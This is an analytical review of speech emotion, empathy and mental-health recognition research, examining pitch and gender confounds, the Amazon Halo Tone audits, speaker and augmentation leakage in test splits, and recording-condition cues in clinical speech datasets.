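In *Detecting Empathy in Speech*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured pitch directly. They searched YouTube for terms such as "empathy" and "empathetic training" and collected 346 videos, including training films, acted therapy sessions, interviews, television scenes and TED talks. About 62% of the videos were acted. Annotators cut 1,718 segments, each a natural sentence by one speaker, from 65 of the videos and labelled 771 empathetic and 947 neutral.

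The empathetic segments had lower average pitch (t = −11.6) and lower average intensity (t = −10.5). They were also slower and varied less in pitch but more in intensity. Chen and colleagues compare this lower, softer, slower voice to a typical "therapist tone".

A t statistic is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, so it grows with the number of segments. With these numbers, −11.6 corresponds to a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations. If pitch in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, labeling every segment with pitch below the midpoint between the two averages as empathetic would be right about 61% of the time in a balanced sample. The opposite rule would be right about 39% of the time, so a model could learn it only from a different collection.

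The direction agrees with the oncology recordings and with the motivational interviewing study in which high, loud utterances went with lower ratings. Chen and colleagues also cite research on Italian call centres, where both men and women used lower pitch and intensity in empathetic speech. But their comparison doesn't separate men from women, or a speaker's usual pitch from a temporary change, so an uneven mix of speakers could produce the same result. Suppose women average 200 Hz and men 120 Hz, with a standard deviation of 25 Hz within each gender. If women spoke two-thirds of the neutral segments and one-third of the empathetic ones, the empathetic segments would be 27 Hz lower, or about 0.59 standard deviations, even if nobody lowered their pitch. Chen and colleagues report the speakers' genders by video, not by type of segment, so we can't tell how much this affected the result.

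The setting is another possible confound. One of the neutral segments in this collection begins "In fact research suggests we spend about 55 percent of our day", which sounds like part of a talk. People tend to speak louder and at a higher pitch when addressing an audience than when comforting someone across a table. If many of the neutral segments come from talks, the measured difference is partly a difference in setting. The search terms matter too, because they can turn up videos made to teach empathy, in which an actor may be performing a conventional idea of how it sounds.

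Chen and colleagues came closest to showing that a classifier uses pitch when they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 12 acoustic features. Average pitch and the variation in intensity were the two most important features. Each had about 11% of the total importance, compared with 8% if all the features had been equally important. But the model was right only 54% of the time, unexpectedly worse than the 61% estimated for pitch alone. The pitch difference may have been specific to particular videos and not carried over to the test segments. Chance may also have played a part, since the test set had only about 300 segments.

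### Did the sound add 25 points?

In the main experiment, a RoBERTa model that read only the transcript had an accuracy of 0.528. Adding 384 acoustic features raised the accuracy to 0.781. Chen and colleagues conclude that text alone may not be enough to convey empathy.

The text model's accuracy of 0.528 is suspiciously low. Chen and colleagues balanced the two classes before splitting the data, but the accuracies they give for each class imply that about 65% of the validation segments were empathetic. (The text model classified 54.5% of the empathetic segments and 49.6% of the neutral ones correctly, which average to 52.8% only if the mix is about 65 to 35.) A program that always answered "empathetic" would therefore have beaten the text model by 12 points. The combined model beat that program by 13 points, so it had learned something, but about half of its apparent gain came from comparing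 it with a text model that did worse than always giving the same answer.

The models also differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues retrained RoBERTa for the text-only model, but kept it fixed in the combined model and added several new layers on top. They picked the best of the combined model's ten rounds of training using the same segments on which they reported its accuracy. They didn't report a model that used only the 384 acoustic features, which would have been the simplest way to find out what the sound contributed.

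*Mixed Signals* (Srikanth, Chen and Hirschberg, 2025) used the same 1,718 segments with newer audio models, a video model, and a different way of training RoBERTa. The text model now scored 0.75.

| Input | 2024 accuracy | 2025 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text (RoBERTa) | 0.528 | 0.75 |
| Sound | 0.540 (12 features) | 0.72 (HuBERT) |
| Video | – | 0.77 (VideoMAE) |
| Text and sound | 0.781 | – |
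| Text, sound and video | – | 0.76 |

If a model can reach 0.75 from words alone, acoustics did not add 25 points to what the words could provide. In the 2025 results, adding sound and video to the text raised the score by one point, and the combined model did no better than video alone. With about 172 test segments, each score has a standard error of roughly three points, so the 2025 scores for the best text, sound, video and combined models are practically indistinguishable.

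One reason for the change could be that the 2024 text model was badly trained. The words did contain usable information, since the neutral segments scored 63 on a standard reading-ease scale, where higher means easier, and the empathetic ones scored 30.

The other possible reason is the way the researchers divided the data. Chen and colleagues kept groups of segments together, so that no group appeared in both the training and the validation data. They don't say what the groups were, but grouping by video or speaker would explain the lopsided validation set. Srikanth and colleagues split the segments at random and mention no grouping. Videos had 26 segments on average, so a typical test segment would have had about 21 from the same video in the training data. A text model could have benefited from recurring names and topics, a sound model from familiar voices and rooms, and a video model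 from familiar faces and sets.

Both explanations could be partly right. Training the 2024 and 2025 text models on both kinds of split would show how much each explanation contributed. Until someone does that, the 0.72 for sound alone shows that the recordings contain information about the label, but not that a model could use it on a new speaker.

### Longer segments as a cue

Empathetic segments lasted 3.74 seconds on average and neutral ones 2.43 seconds. A model could use length to tell them apart, even though length is a poor measure of empathy, since an empathetic reply like "I can understand that" takes about a second.

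The 384 acoustic features in the 2024 model contain information about the length of the recording. According to audEERING's *Get started* guide to openSMILE, the software that computes them, the set consists of 12 summaries of each of 32 measurements. Two of the 12 are the positions of the highest and lowest values, counted in slices from the start of the recording. The highest value in a two-second clip can't occur three seconds in, so these 64 position features tend to be larger for longer clips. The random forest's 12 features included no such positions, and its accuracy was only 0.540.

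The evidence for this shortcut is still circumstantial. The larger set also describes voice quality in much more detail, which could explain its better performance. Word count gives a text model a rough measure of length, but this didn't help the 2024 text model. Training a classifier on length alone would be a quick check, but neither paper does this.

### Where the words and the voice disagree

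Srikanth and colleagues focused mainly on the segments where their models disagreed. The text and sound models disagreed on 34% of the test segments, and the sound and video models on 25%. The combined model disagreed with the text model on 21% and with the sound model on 38%, which Srikanth and colleagues take as a sign that it relied more on the words.

They then compared the segments that both the sound model and the combined model classified correctly with those that only one of them did. The segments that both classified correctly had higher average pitch, and the difference was clearest against segments that only the combined model classified correctly (p = 0.0001). The sound model may need a high voice to work well, or more of these higher-pitched segments may have been neutral, since neutral segments in this collection tend to have higher pitch. Comparing segments within each label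 would separate the two explanations. The segments that both models classified correctly also had higher arousal, which tends to raise pitch.

Some of these segments were hard for people too. One of the paper's authors and a colleague labelled 204 examples twice, first from the text, sound or video alone and then from the full clip. Srikanth and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

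| Segments | Kappa with one kind of input | Kappa with the full clip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both models right | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Both models wrong | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Only the single-input model right | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Only the combined model right | 0.48 | 0.22 |

Seeing and hearing everything made the two annotators agree more on examples where the models agreed, and less on examples where the models disagreed. Each row has only about 51 examples, so the individual figures are imprecise, but they suggest that some of the models' apparent errors come from uncertainty in the labels. For example, the segment "I assume you don't know who emailed me for the emergency sessions" has the official label "empathetic", but one annotator called it neutral and the other empathetic.

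Uncertain labels make shortcuts harder to detect. When people disagree about whether a speaker is being empathetic, a model's scores can look defensible even if they are based on pitch.

### Tests that would settle the question

None of the three papers tests whether a model uses pitch as a shortcut. The Columbia collection suits such tests because it includes both men and women and, according to Srikanth and colleagues, is publicly available. In all the tests below, segments from the same speaker or video should stay on the same side of the split.

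| Test | Result that would point to a shortcut |
| --- | --- |
| Train separate models on average pitch alone, the speaker's gender alone and clip length alone | One of them does about as well as the full model |
| Retrain a feature-based model with each speaker's pitch measured relative to his or her own average | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Test on clips chosen so that empathetic and neutral speech have the same average pitch, then on clips where the empathetic speech is higher | Accuracy falls towards chance, then below it |
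| Train on women and test on men, then the reverse | The model scores the other gender too high or too low as a group |
| Raise and lower the F0 of each clip without changing its words, timing, loudness or formants | The scores change but listeners' ratings don't |

The first four tests can give evidence for or against a pitch shortcut, but pitch varies along with many other properties of a voice. For example, a model that fails when empathetic speech is higher in pitch might be using vocal effort. The last test, a counterfactual test, is the only one that changes pitch by itself. It also works on models that use embeddings, such as HuBERT.

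Lowering a voice from 200 Hz to 180 Hz could also leave traces of the processing, so the lowered clip should be compared with one run through the same software with its pitch unchanged. If the model gives the lowered clip a higher score, the model uses pitch. Whether that is an error depends on how listeners rate the same two clips. If they also find the lower voice more empathetic, the model's use of pitch tracks perceived empathy. If they find both voices equally empathetic, the model has learned something about the speakers in its training data.

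## Amazon Halo and the scoring of women's and men's voices

In August 2020 Amazon announced the Halo, a fitness wristband with microphones and a feature called Tone. Amazon's *A new tool to help you understand and improve your social wellbeing* presents Tone as a way to improve communication and relationships by scoring the positivity and energy of the wearer's voice. The phone app also labelled voices with adjectives such as "stern", "dismissive" and "skeptical". Tone didn't score empathy, but a voice labelled dismissive or condescending is unlikely to score well for it.

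According to SlashGear, Amazon said Tone compared pitch, intensity, tempo and rhythm with a profile of the wearer's own voice. The Independent's *Halo* reports that Amazon called making Tone work for multiple genders a top priority. Amazon didn't publish which recordings it trained Tone on.

### The same sentences from women and men

Yeung, Iqbal and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Biases in Tone Analysis*, tested whether the Halo gave women and men different adjectives. They first used one masculine and one feminine synthetic voice to check whether the words spoken affected the adjectives. Both voices got "focused", "knowledgeable" and "confident" for neutral sentences. About a fifth of the 122 emotion words they inserted into the sentence "I am feeling really … today" changed the adjectives, so a fair comparison needed women and men to say the same things.

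The main test used RAVDESS, a collection of recordings in which 12 female and 12 male North American actors say "kids are talking by the door" and "dogs are sitting by the door". Each actor performs eight emotions: neutral, calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, surprised and disgusted. The researchers chose the versions performed at everyday intensity and set aside half of them to make a synthetic copy of each actor's voice. They needed the copies to read the six set phrases that the Halo required before it would recognise its owner.

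The researchers played the other 384 clips through a loudspeaker eight inches from the Halo, five times each because the output varied, and reset the device between clips. The Halo gave three adjectives each time, for a total of 5,760, half of them for women. The researchers measured how positive each adjective was using published word ratings on a nine-point scale, where "confident" scores 7.56 and "stern" 3.9.

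| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive adjectives | 49% | 76% |
| Negative adjectives | 40% | 15% |
| Average rating of the adjectives | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| "Confident" | 17.4% | 26.1% |
| "Knowledgeable" | 8.3% | 18.4% |
| "Stern" | 9.1% | 4.3% |
| "Dismissive" | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| "Stubborn" | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Twelve adjectives were significantly more common for women, all of them negative. Four were more common for men, all of them positive.

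Judged by the emotions the actors were performing, though, Tone was less accurate for men. Half the clips expressed sadness, anger, fear or disgust, so the women's 40% negative adjectives was closer to the right share than the men's 15%. When the actors performed disgust, about 59% of the women's adjectives were negative, compared with 9% of the men's. Men performing disgust mostly got "confident", "knowledgeable" and "focused", the same three adjectives that the synthetic voices got for neutral sentences. Tone seems to have given men these default adjectives much of the time, whatever emotion they were expressing. It wasn't reliable for women either, since women performing happiness often got "opinionated" and "stern".

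The significance tests overstate the precision because the 5,760 adjectives come from only 24 actors; Sanjeewa's analysis of the helpline calls also overstates its precision. The 25-point gap in negative adjectives is between 1.4 standard errors, if each actor counts as one observation, and 5.6, if each clip does. At 1.4 standard errors, the gap could easily be chance.

The synthetic voices are another weakness. If Tone compared each clip with the owner's profile, as Amazon said, it compared a real actor's voice with a computer-generated imitation of it. Yeung and colleagues expected any resulting errors to affect women and men equally, but couldn't confirm this.

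### Ordinary speakers reading aloud

A second audit found much smaller gender differences in the Halo's numerical scores. Holliday and Reed (2025), in *Gender and racial bias issues in a commercial “tone of voice” analysis*, recorded 33 women and 25 men from the American Midwest reading three standard passages. Women averaged 50.4 out of 100 for Positivity and men 50.2. Holliday and Reed suspect the Positivity score came from the words alone, which would explain why everyone got nearly the same result.

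Women scored about 0.2 points lower on Energy than men of the same race, and Black speakers scored about 0.5 points lower than white speakers of the same gender. Holliday and Reed conclude that the scores were biased against both women and Black speakers. But individual scores had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the gender gap is tiny. Holliday and Reed describe the racial gap as moderate, at 0.47 standard deviations for men and 0.37 for women, but the averages and standard deviations they report imply only about 0.15 and 0.13. One of their tests has 786,212 degrees of freedom, apparently because they counted every acoustic measurement as a separate observation.

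The adjectives differed more. Only Black women got "condescending", only Black men got "irritated", and only white women got "miserable", "afraid" or "anxious". No adjective was unique to white men. These counts are hard to interpret, because "interested" appears more than 80,000 times for 58 speakers. The same utterances must be counted many times, so the 51 instances of "condescending" could come from a single utterance.

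Holliday and Reed also looked for the acoustic features behind the scores. They used LASSO regression, which chooses weights that minimise

Σ(actual score − predicted score)² + λ × Σ|weight|

The second term penalises large weights, so features that add little end up with a weight of zero. None of the 37 acoustic measures, including F0, was a major contributor to either score.

This is some evidence against the idea that the scores depended on average pitch, but the test could have missed such an effect. Gender was in the same regression, and when two features are correlated, LASSO tends to give the weight to one and shrink the other. Holliday and Reed also measured F0 sound by sound, whereas each score covered a whole utterance, sometimes more than a minute long. They did find a small interaction between gender and F0 for Energy, which they interpret as a penalty for women with lower voices.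 But the coefficient is negative (−0.123), which would normally mean that higher pitch counted more against women than against men.

Researchers can no longer test the Halo because Amazon stopped supporting it on July 31, 2023. Amazon refunded purchases from the previous 12 months. Android Authority quotes an Amazon executive blaming a crowded market and an uncertain economy. Amazon made the decision before Yeung and colleagues published their audit, so the audit can't have caused it.

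### Where a gender difference can come from

Women and men may have received different adjectives because they spoke differently, because the people who labelled the training data judged them differently, or because the model introduced a difference of its own. As a simplification, these contributions add up:

total gap = S + L + M

S is the gap due to real differences in how women and men spoke. L is the gap in how listeners judge women and men who speak the same way, which a model can learn from the listeners' labels. M is the gap the model adds, for example by treating a high average pitch as a sign of attitude.

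Yeung and colleagues measured the total at 1.1 points on the nine-point scale. Using the same sentences and emotions ruled out differences in wording, but not in performance. For instance, the actresses may have expressed disgust more openly than the actors. The audit lists biased training data and a reliance on pitch as possible causes but tests neither.

An outside auditor with a working device could ask new listeners to choose adjectives for the same clips. If the women's clips averaged 0.8 points lower than the men's, S + L would be 0.8 and M would be 0.3. To separate S from L, the auditor could keep each performance and change only the apparent gender of the voice, much as Garnham and colleagues did with children's formants. Any change in the listeners' ratings would then be L. Shifting only the pitch would show whether the model used pitch.

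Without the training data, an auditor still couldn't tell how a bias got into the model. The new listeners might judge voices differently from the people who labelled Amazon's training data. A model might also associate high pitch with sternness because its labellers did, or because its training data happened to include more stern women than stern men. These explanations can overlap, since biased labels are one way a model could learn to treat pitch as a sign of attitude.

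The evidence is slightly against the idea that Halo simply rated high voices as more negative. It gave the feminine synthetic voice the same adjectives as the masculine one for neutral sentences, although that is only one pair of voices. Comparing wearers with their own profile should also have cancelled out their average pitch, but not necessarily every effect of pitch. A 20% rise is 40 Hz for a voice at 200 Hz and 24 Hz for a voice at 120 Hz, so a model that measured changes in hertz could rate women as more agitated even after subtracting each speaker's average.

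Amazon sold Tone as a guide to how the wearer sounded to other people. By that standard, S and L belong in the score and only M is an error. But if the score includes L, women who follow it will be changing how they speak to suit a prejudice.

### Gender gaps in research models

Researchers can look for the causes more easily in models they have trained themselves. In *Emo-bias*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained 96 emotion recognisers, 16 on each of six speech collections (four in English and two in Mandarin). In each group of 16, fifteen used different self-supervised speech networks, which had already learned from unlabelled recordings, and the other used a set of conventional acoustic features.

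They measured performance with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For happiness, for example, precision is the share of the clips a model labels happy that really have that label. Lin and colleagues subtracted the men's F1 from the women's for each emotion. Across all emotions, women's scores were higher in five of the six collections, by at most 2.5 points on average. Individual emotions had much larger gaps. In BIIC-Podcast, a Mandarin collection, F1 was about 29 points higher for women on happiness and 25 points higher for men on neutral speech.

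Lin and colleagues report that models trained on the two Mandarin collections had higher F1 for women on positive emotions and for men on negative ones. Their summary measure shows this pattern for all 32 of these models, whereas results for the English collections were mixed. The description fits NNIME, where the models did better for men on anger, frustration and disappointment. It fits BIIC-Podcast less well, because the result there comes almost entirely from happiness. On average, the BIIC-Podcast models did slightly better for women on sadness and about equally well for both genders on anger and fear.

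One possible cause is the mix of emotions in the training data. Lin and colleagues found that the gender gap in F1 tended to favour women on emotions that were more common among the women's training clips. The correlation across emotions ranged from 0.35 to 1.00 in the four acted collections, depending on the model, and from 0.22 to 0.62 in the two podcast collections. Each correlation covers only four to eleven emotions, so few would be convincing alone.

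Part of this link may come from the way F1 is calculated. Suppose a model recognises 70% of happy clips and wrongly labels 10% of other clips as happy, for women and men alike. If 30% of the women's clips and 10% of the men's are happy, F1 is 0.72 for women and 0.54 for men. The gap is 18 points even though the model is equally good at recognising happiness in both.

Comparing F1 scores across genders can also miss bias in the labels. Suppose 50 women and 50 men say the same things equally sternly, and listeners label 40 of the women and 20 of the men as stern. A model that copies these labels exactly gets a perfect F1 for both genders, with no gap between them. Lin and colleagues' results therefore can't show how much of the gender pattern in the labels came from the speakers and how much from the listeners. The Halo audit could at least compare the output with what the actors intended.

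The pretrained networks explained little of the gap. Lin and colleagues found that in all 15 networks, embeddings of female voices were closer to those of positive speech than embeddings of male voices were. But networks with a stronger association didn't consistently produce a larger gap in the finished emotion recogniser. The correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.56, and the largest ones had opposite signs for different collections. This comparison can't rule out an effect that all the networks share equally, though such an effect would be hard to reconcile with the mixed results in English.

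*Learning More with Less* (2025) complicates this finding, because changing how a network was adapted to Urdu before the emotion training reversed the gender gap. The original model was right for 74% of female and 54% of male speakers. A version first trained to tell Urdu speakers apart was right for 41% of female and 73% of male speakers, and its overall performance was better because 86% of the data was male. A third version, adapted without comparing speakers, was right for 55% of female and 66% of male speakers. No similar reversal appeared in the paper's other collections, and the female figures come from a small part of the Urdu data, so the result doesn't show that pretraining usually affects the gender gap, only that it can.

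Other recent work still finds gender gaps. *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition* (Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller, 2026) found indications of gender bias in HuBERT and WavLM models trained on CREMA-D, one of the collections that Lin and colleagues used. *CO-VADA* (2025) reports a gender gap of 0.278 in recall, which its debiasing method reduced to 0.233. Recall doesn't depend on how common an emotion is, so differences in emotion frequency can't explain that gap through arithmetic alone. *EMO-Debias* (2025) deliberately varied the ratio of men to women within each emotion in the training data, which studies imbalance more directly than correlating it with the results.

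### Screening for anxiety and depression

In mental health screening, the labels usually come from the speakers' own answers to a questionnaire, not from listeners, which avoids one of these problems. But pitch can still mislead a model if women and men have different rates of the condition. In *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024) studied interviews with 44 women and 63 men. Seventeen of the women (39%) and 14 of the men (22%) met the questionnaire's threshold for depression. Four of the five acoustic features most strongly associated with depression were measures of F0, and all four were among the 20 features that best distinguished women from men.

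A model could therefore do better than chance by using pitch to guess gender. If it flagged every woman and no man as depressed, it would correctly classify 17 of the 31 people with depression and 49 of the 76 without it, for a balanced accuracy (the average of those two rates) of about 60%. Within each gender, though, its balanced accuracy would be 50%, no better than chance. Yang and colleagues reported balanced accuracy separately for women and men, which exposes this shortcut.

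Yang and colleagues' model with all 88 acoustic features had a balanced accuracy of 53% for women and 50% for men, and it flagged only one woman and one man as depressed. After they selected ten features and transformed them to carry less information about gender, balanced accuracy rose to 65% for women and 63% for men.

Strain (2024) wrote in the university's press release, *AI for mental health screening may carry biases based on gender, race*, that the tools seemed to underdiagnose women more than men. That summary is doubtful, because the original model missed almost everyone with depression, and most of the transformed models flagged significantly too many men. Those models' errors in the number of women flagged went in both directions and weren't statistically significant.

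Yang and colleagues also used a model to estimate self-reported anxiety from the pitch, loudness, jitter and shimmer (small cycle-to-cycle variation in loudness) of 30 people speaking in public. The relative error was 0.075 for women and 0.051 for men. But the model predicted almost the same anxiety for everyone. Its average estimates for six groups, defined by gender and ethnicity, were all between 50 and 52, while the groups' actual averages ranged from 42 to 57. It was least accurate for African American women, whose reported anxiety was furthest below the model's usual estimate. A model can therefore have a gender gap in error because it has learned very little from the voice, rather than because it has learned a false rule about pitch.

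## Test scores earned from the speaker or the recording

Many published accuracies for speech emotion recognition come from tests on speakers who were also in the training data. Researchers often set aside a random selection of clips for testing, which puts the same speakers in both sets. As early as 2004, *Detecting User Engagement in Everyday Conversations* warned against assuming that results for acted speech and familiar speakers would hold for new speakers in real life.

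In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) measured how much accuracy drops when models are tested on new speakers. Their October audit covers seven model configurations from five papers. They trained and tested each on three collections of acted speech, RAVDESS (24 speakers), EMO-DB (10) and SAVEE (4), once with a random split and once with a speaker-independent test. They also ran one configuration, EmoFormer, on EARS, which has 107 speakers. Accuracy was lower on the speaker-independent test in every comparison, falling from 80.4% to 49.6% on EARS and by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points in the others.

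The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with the random split and then with new speakers. "Augmented" configurations add altered copies of the clips to the data, for example with noise or a shifted pitch.

| Configuration | Augmented | RAVDESS | EMO-DB | SAVEE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ahmed A | Yes | 84.7 → 36.9 | 92.5 → 54.9 | 88.1 → 25.0 |
| Ahmed B | Yes | 83.1 → 41.0 | 91.7 → 55.4 | 84.4 → 24.8 |
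| Ahmed C | Yes | 82.2 → 38.2 | 92.3 → 53.0 | 83.3 → 28.5 |
| EmoFormer | Yes | 91.5 → 55.2 | 93.4 → 64.2 | 89.1 → 29.6 |
| Li | No | 74.2 → 52.1 | 79.0 → 60.0 | 64.4 → 33.0 |
| Kumar | No | 52.4 → 38.5 | 61.7 → 53.4 | 54.9 → 33.1 |
| Frozen wav2vec2 | No | 84.7 → 70.8 | 96.8 → 89.9 | 84.4 → 58.8 |

Accuracy fell most for Ahmed A, a neural network that takes 155 acoustic measurements as input. With a random split, it classified 88.1% of the SAVEE test clips correctly. For the speaker-independent test, Baah-Mensah and Owusu kept one of the four men for testing and another for deciding when to stop training, which left two to train on. (The audit's text gives three training speakers, but the protocol it describes implies two.) They repeated this with each man as the test speaker, and the average accuracy was 25.0%.

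The audit compares this with a chance level of 14.3%, or one in seven, but a program that always answered "neutral" would also score 25%. According to the University of Surrey's *Corpus design* page, SAVEE has 15 sentences for each of six emotions. The collection has 480 clips, so 30 of each man's 120 clips are neutral. Ahmed A didn't answer "neutral" every time, because its average recall was 21.1%, and always answering "neutral" would give 14.3%. Together, the two figures imply that it got about half of the neutral clips right and 16% of the others.

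The model in *Emotion Recognition from Speech Using Wav2vec 2.0 Embeddings* (Pepino, Riera and Ferrer, 2021) had the smallest drop in accuracy, from 96.8% to 89.9% on EMO-DB. It uses wav2vec 2.0, a network pretrained on 960 hours of unlabelled speech. Pepino and colleagues kept this network fixed and trained only a small emotion classifier on its output.

### Recognising the actor is not enough

Every actor in the acted collections performs every emotion, so the speaker's identity carries almost no information about the label. Baah-Mensah and Owusu therefore can't be right, as stated, to conclude that most of the published performance on these collections comes from recognising speakers, not emotions. A program that identified all four SAVEE men perfectly but used no other information could do no better than label every clip neutral, which would score 25%. On RAVDESS, each actor has 4 neutral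 clips and 8 of each of the other seven emotions, so the same program would get at most 8 out of 60 right, or 13%. The four augmented configurations scored between 82% and 92% on RAVDESS with a random split, so they must have used something that changes with the emotion.

A speaker's identity can still help in combination with other cues. Suppose one man's pitch averages 100 Hz when he is neutral and 130 Hz when he is angry, and another's averages 130 Hz and 160 Hz. A clip at 130 Hz is angry if it comes from the first man and neutral if it comes from the second. A model trained on both men can learn to tell them apart and classify both clips correctly, but this doesn't help it classify a 130 Hz clip from a third man who wasn't in the training data.

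A rule like this measures emotion, since it compares each man with his own usual voice, and a device that knows its owner's voice could legitimately use it. But the rule is a shortcut in a product for strangers, because a test on familiar speakers greatly overstates how well it will work. The audit is good evidence that these published accuracies don't apply to new speakers, but much weaker evidence about why they don't.

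### What else changed between the two tests

Baah-Mensah and Owusu held out the test speakers so that the model could not memorise how those actors perform each emotion. In RAVDESS, each actor says each sentence twice with the same emotion and intensity. A random split will often put one take in the training data and the other in the test data. A model can then match the two takes without learning anything about the emotion in general.

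They also removed altered copies of the test clips. The papers behind the augmented configurations made the copies before splitting the data. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) warns that, in the worst case, this produces a test set made up mostly of variants of the training samples. A model can then get the labels right just by recognising the recordings. For example, if software makes three altered copies of each clip and each of the four versions has a 20% chance of going into the test set, a test clip has a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) of having at least one other version in the training data.

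The results fit this explanation. On all three collections, each of the four augmented configurations lost more accuracy than any of the three without augmentation. The augmented ones lost 46 points on average, and the others lost 18. But the configurations differ in other ways too, and the Kumar model had less accuracy to lose because it never learned the task well. The audit also describes the augmentation inconsistently. According to one passage, it was identical in both conditions, but according to another, only the training data was augmented and the speaker-independent test used clean recordings.

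The EARS result is the best evidence that copies affect test scores. EARS has 749 clips from 107 speakers in seven emotions, which is exactly one clip per speaker per emotion if they are evenly spread. With a random split of the original clips, the model could then learn how a test speaker performs the tested emotion only from an altered copy or another piece of the same recording. Yet EmoFormer lost 31 points when tested on new speakers. Some of this loss could come from no longer having the speaker's other six emotions in the training data, which would reveal the speaker's usual voice.

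The number of training speakers changed as well. A random split of SAVEE lets a model learn from all four men, but the speaker-independent test left only two to train on, too few to show how anger varies between people. All seven configurations lost the most on SAVEE, but they lost the least on EMO-DB, which has fewer speakers than RAVDESS, so the number of speakers can't be the only cause. Task difficulty also matters. When Baah-Mensah and Owusu used only four of the seven emotions in EMO-DB, the Li model's drop shrank from 19 points to 7 and the Kumar model's from 8 to 3.

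Two experiments would separate the causes. One would keep the random split but make altered copies only of the training clips, so that any loss of accuracy came from removing copies of the test clips. The other would keep the number of speakers constant. On SAVEE, a researcher could train one model on clips from speaker A and half of speaker B's clips, and a second model on the same clips from A and an equal number from speaker C. Testing both models on the other half of B's clips would show how much accuracy improves when the training data includes the test speaker.

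### New speakers reading familiar sentences

A speaker-independent test can miss a larger shortcut if the words reveal the emotion. In *Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion recognition*, Atmaja and Sasou (2022) used a Japanese collection in which 100 people each read 200 sentences, 50 for each of four emotions, with no sentence used for more than one emotion. The model used acoustic features, not a transcript, but these features also reflect which sounds a person is making. They trained the model on 14,400 clips each time and tested it on 400.

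| Test data | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random split | 89.4% |
| New speakers | 86.6% |
| New sentences | 62.4% |
| New speakers and new sentences | 70.7% |

Holding out speakers lowered the score by only 3 points, whereas holding out sentences lowered it by 27. The model had apparently learned the sound of particular sentences, a cue that still worked when a new speaker read them. RAVDESS avoids this problem because its actors say the same two sentences for every emotion.

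Atmaja and Sasou were surprised that new sentences alone were harder than new sentences and new speakers together. The size of the test sets may explain this. If the 400 clips in the new-sentence test came from all 100 speakers, they covered only four sentences, which may have been unusually difficult. Likewise, 400 clips of new speakers reading all 200 sentences would come from just two people, so the 3-point drop for new speakers is also imprecise.

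### Normalising with the test speaker's own voice

Information about the test speakers can also leak in when researchers put the features on a common scale. The usual formula is

z = (x − m) / s

where x is a feature's value, m is its average and s is its standard deviation. Pepino and colleagues tested their frozen wav2vec2 model on RAVDESS actors who weren't in the training data. When m and s came from the training data, average recall was 75.7%. When m and s came from all of each actor's own clips, including the test clips, it was 84.3%. On IEMOCAP, the gain was only 1.4 points.

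The normalisation did not use the test actors' emotion labels, and speaker normalisation can be a legitimate remedy for dependence on the speaker, as in *Speaker Normalization for Self-supervised Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022). But the higher score applies only to a system that already has a varied sample of the user's speech. Each RAVDESS actor recorded the same mix of emotions, so the average of an actor's clips is a good estimate of their usual voice. If a helpline had recordings of a caller only when she was angry, the same formula would make her anger look neutral.

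### When the speaker does give away the label

Baah-Mensah and Owusu suggest that the frozen wav2vec2 model did well because wav2vec 2.0 had removed most information about the speaker, though they call for more testing. This is unlikely, because *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that frozen wav2vec2 features identified which of 38 people was speaking 95.9% of the time, compared with 2.6% by chance. The small emotion classifier may instead have made little use of the speaker's identity, or may have had too little capacity to memorise individual clips. The lack of augmented copies may also have helped.

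Yeh and colleagues studied depression using interviews with 189 people, each labelled depressed or not depressed. Every segment of a person's speech therefore has the same label, so a model trained on some of those segments can label the others correctly just by recognising the speaker. Empathy datasets in which most of a speaker's clips share a rating would allow the same shortcut.

Yeh and colleagues tested the effect of familiar speakers while keeping the amount of training data constant. They tested every model on the same 714 segments from 38 people. One training set had 5,117 segments from other people. The second was the same size but replaced 714 of those segments with different segments from the 38 test speakers. The fine-tuned wav2vec2 network was 97.7% accurate when the training set included the test speakers and 58.7% accurate when it didn't. With the network frozen, accuracy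 fell from 76.8% to 54.1%.

The model is close to useless on new speakers. Always choosing the more common label would apparently have scored 54.8%, because another model in the paper had exactly that accuracy and the F1 score this strategy would produce. The 39-point drop is much better evidence of speaker recognition than the audit's larger drops, because the test clips and the amount of training data stayed the same and a speaker's identity did predict the label.

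### Diagnosing people from silence

Even when a model is tested on new speakers, it can rely on recording conditions, for example if a clinic records all its patients in one room and healthy volunteers in another.

*All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, September 2026) looks for such cues in five collections of clinical speech. One covers depression, two cover Parkinson's disease, and TORGO covers dysarthria, in which poor muscle control makes it hard to speak clearly. Everyone in the fifth, UCLASS, stutters, so Jouaiti and Ma trained models to identify where each recording was made, such as a clinic or University College London.

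They trained separate classifiers on the first second of each recording, on the parts without speech, and on the whole recording. To get the parts without speech, they removed the speech with detection software and joined what was left. They also repeated each experiment after reducing the background noise. None of the test speakers appeared in the training data. The scores below are F1 scores for wav2vec2 features, averaged over the two classes and weighted by class size.

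| Collection | Target | Speakers | First second | No speech | Whole recording | No speech, noise reduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 15 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Extended DAIC | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 128 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's | 37 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's | 112 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

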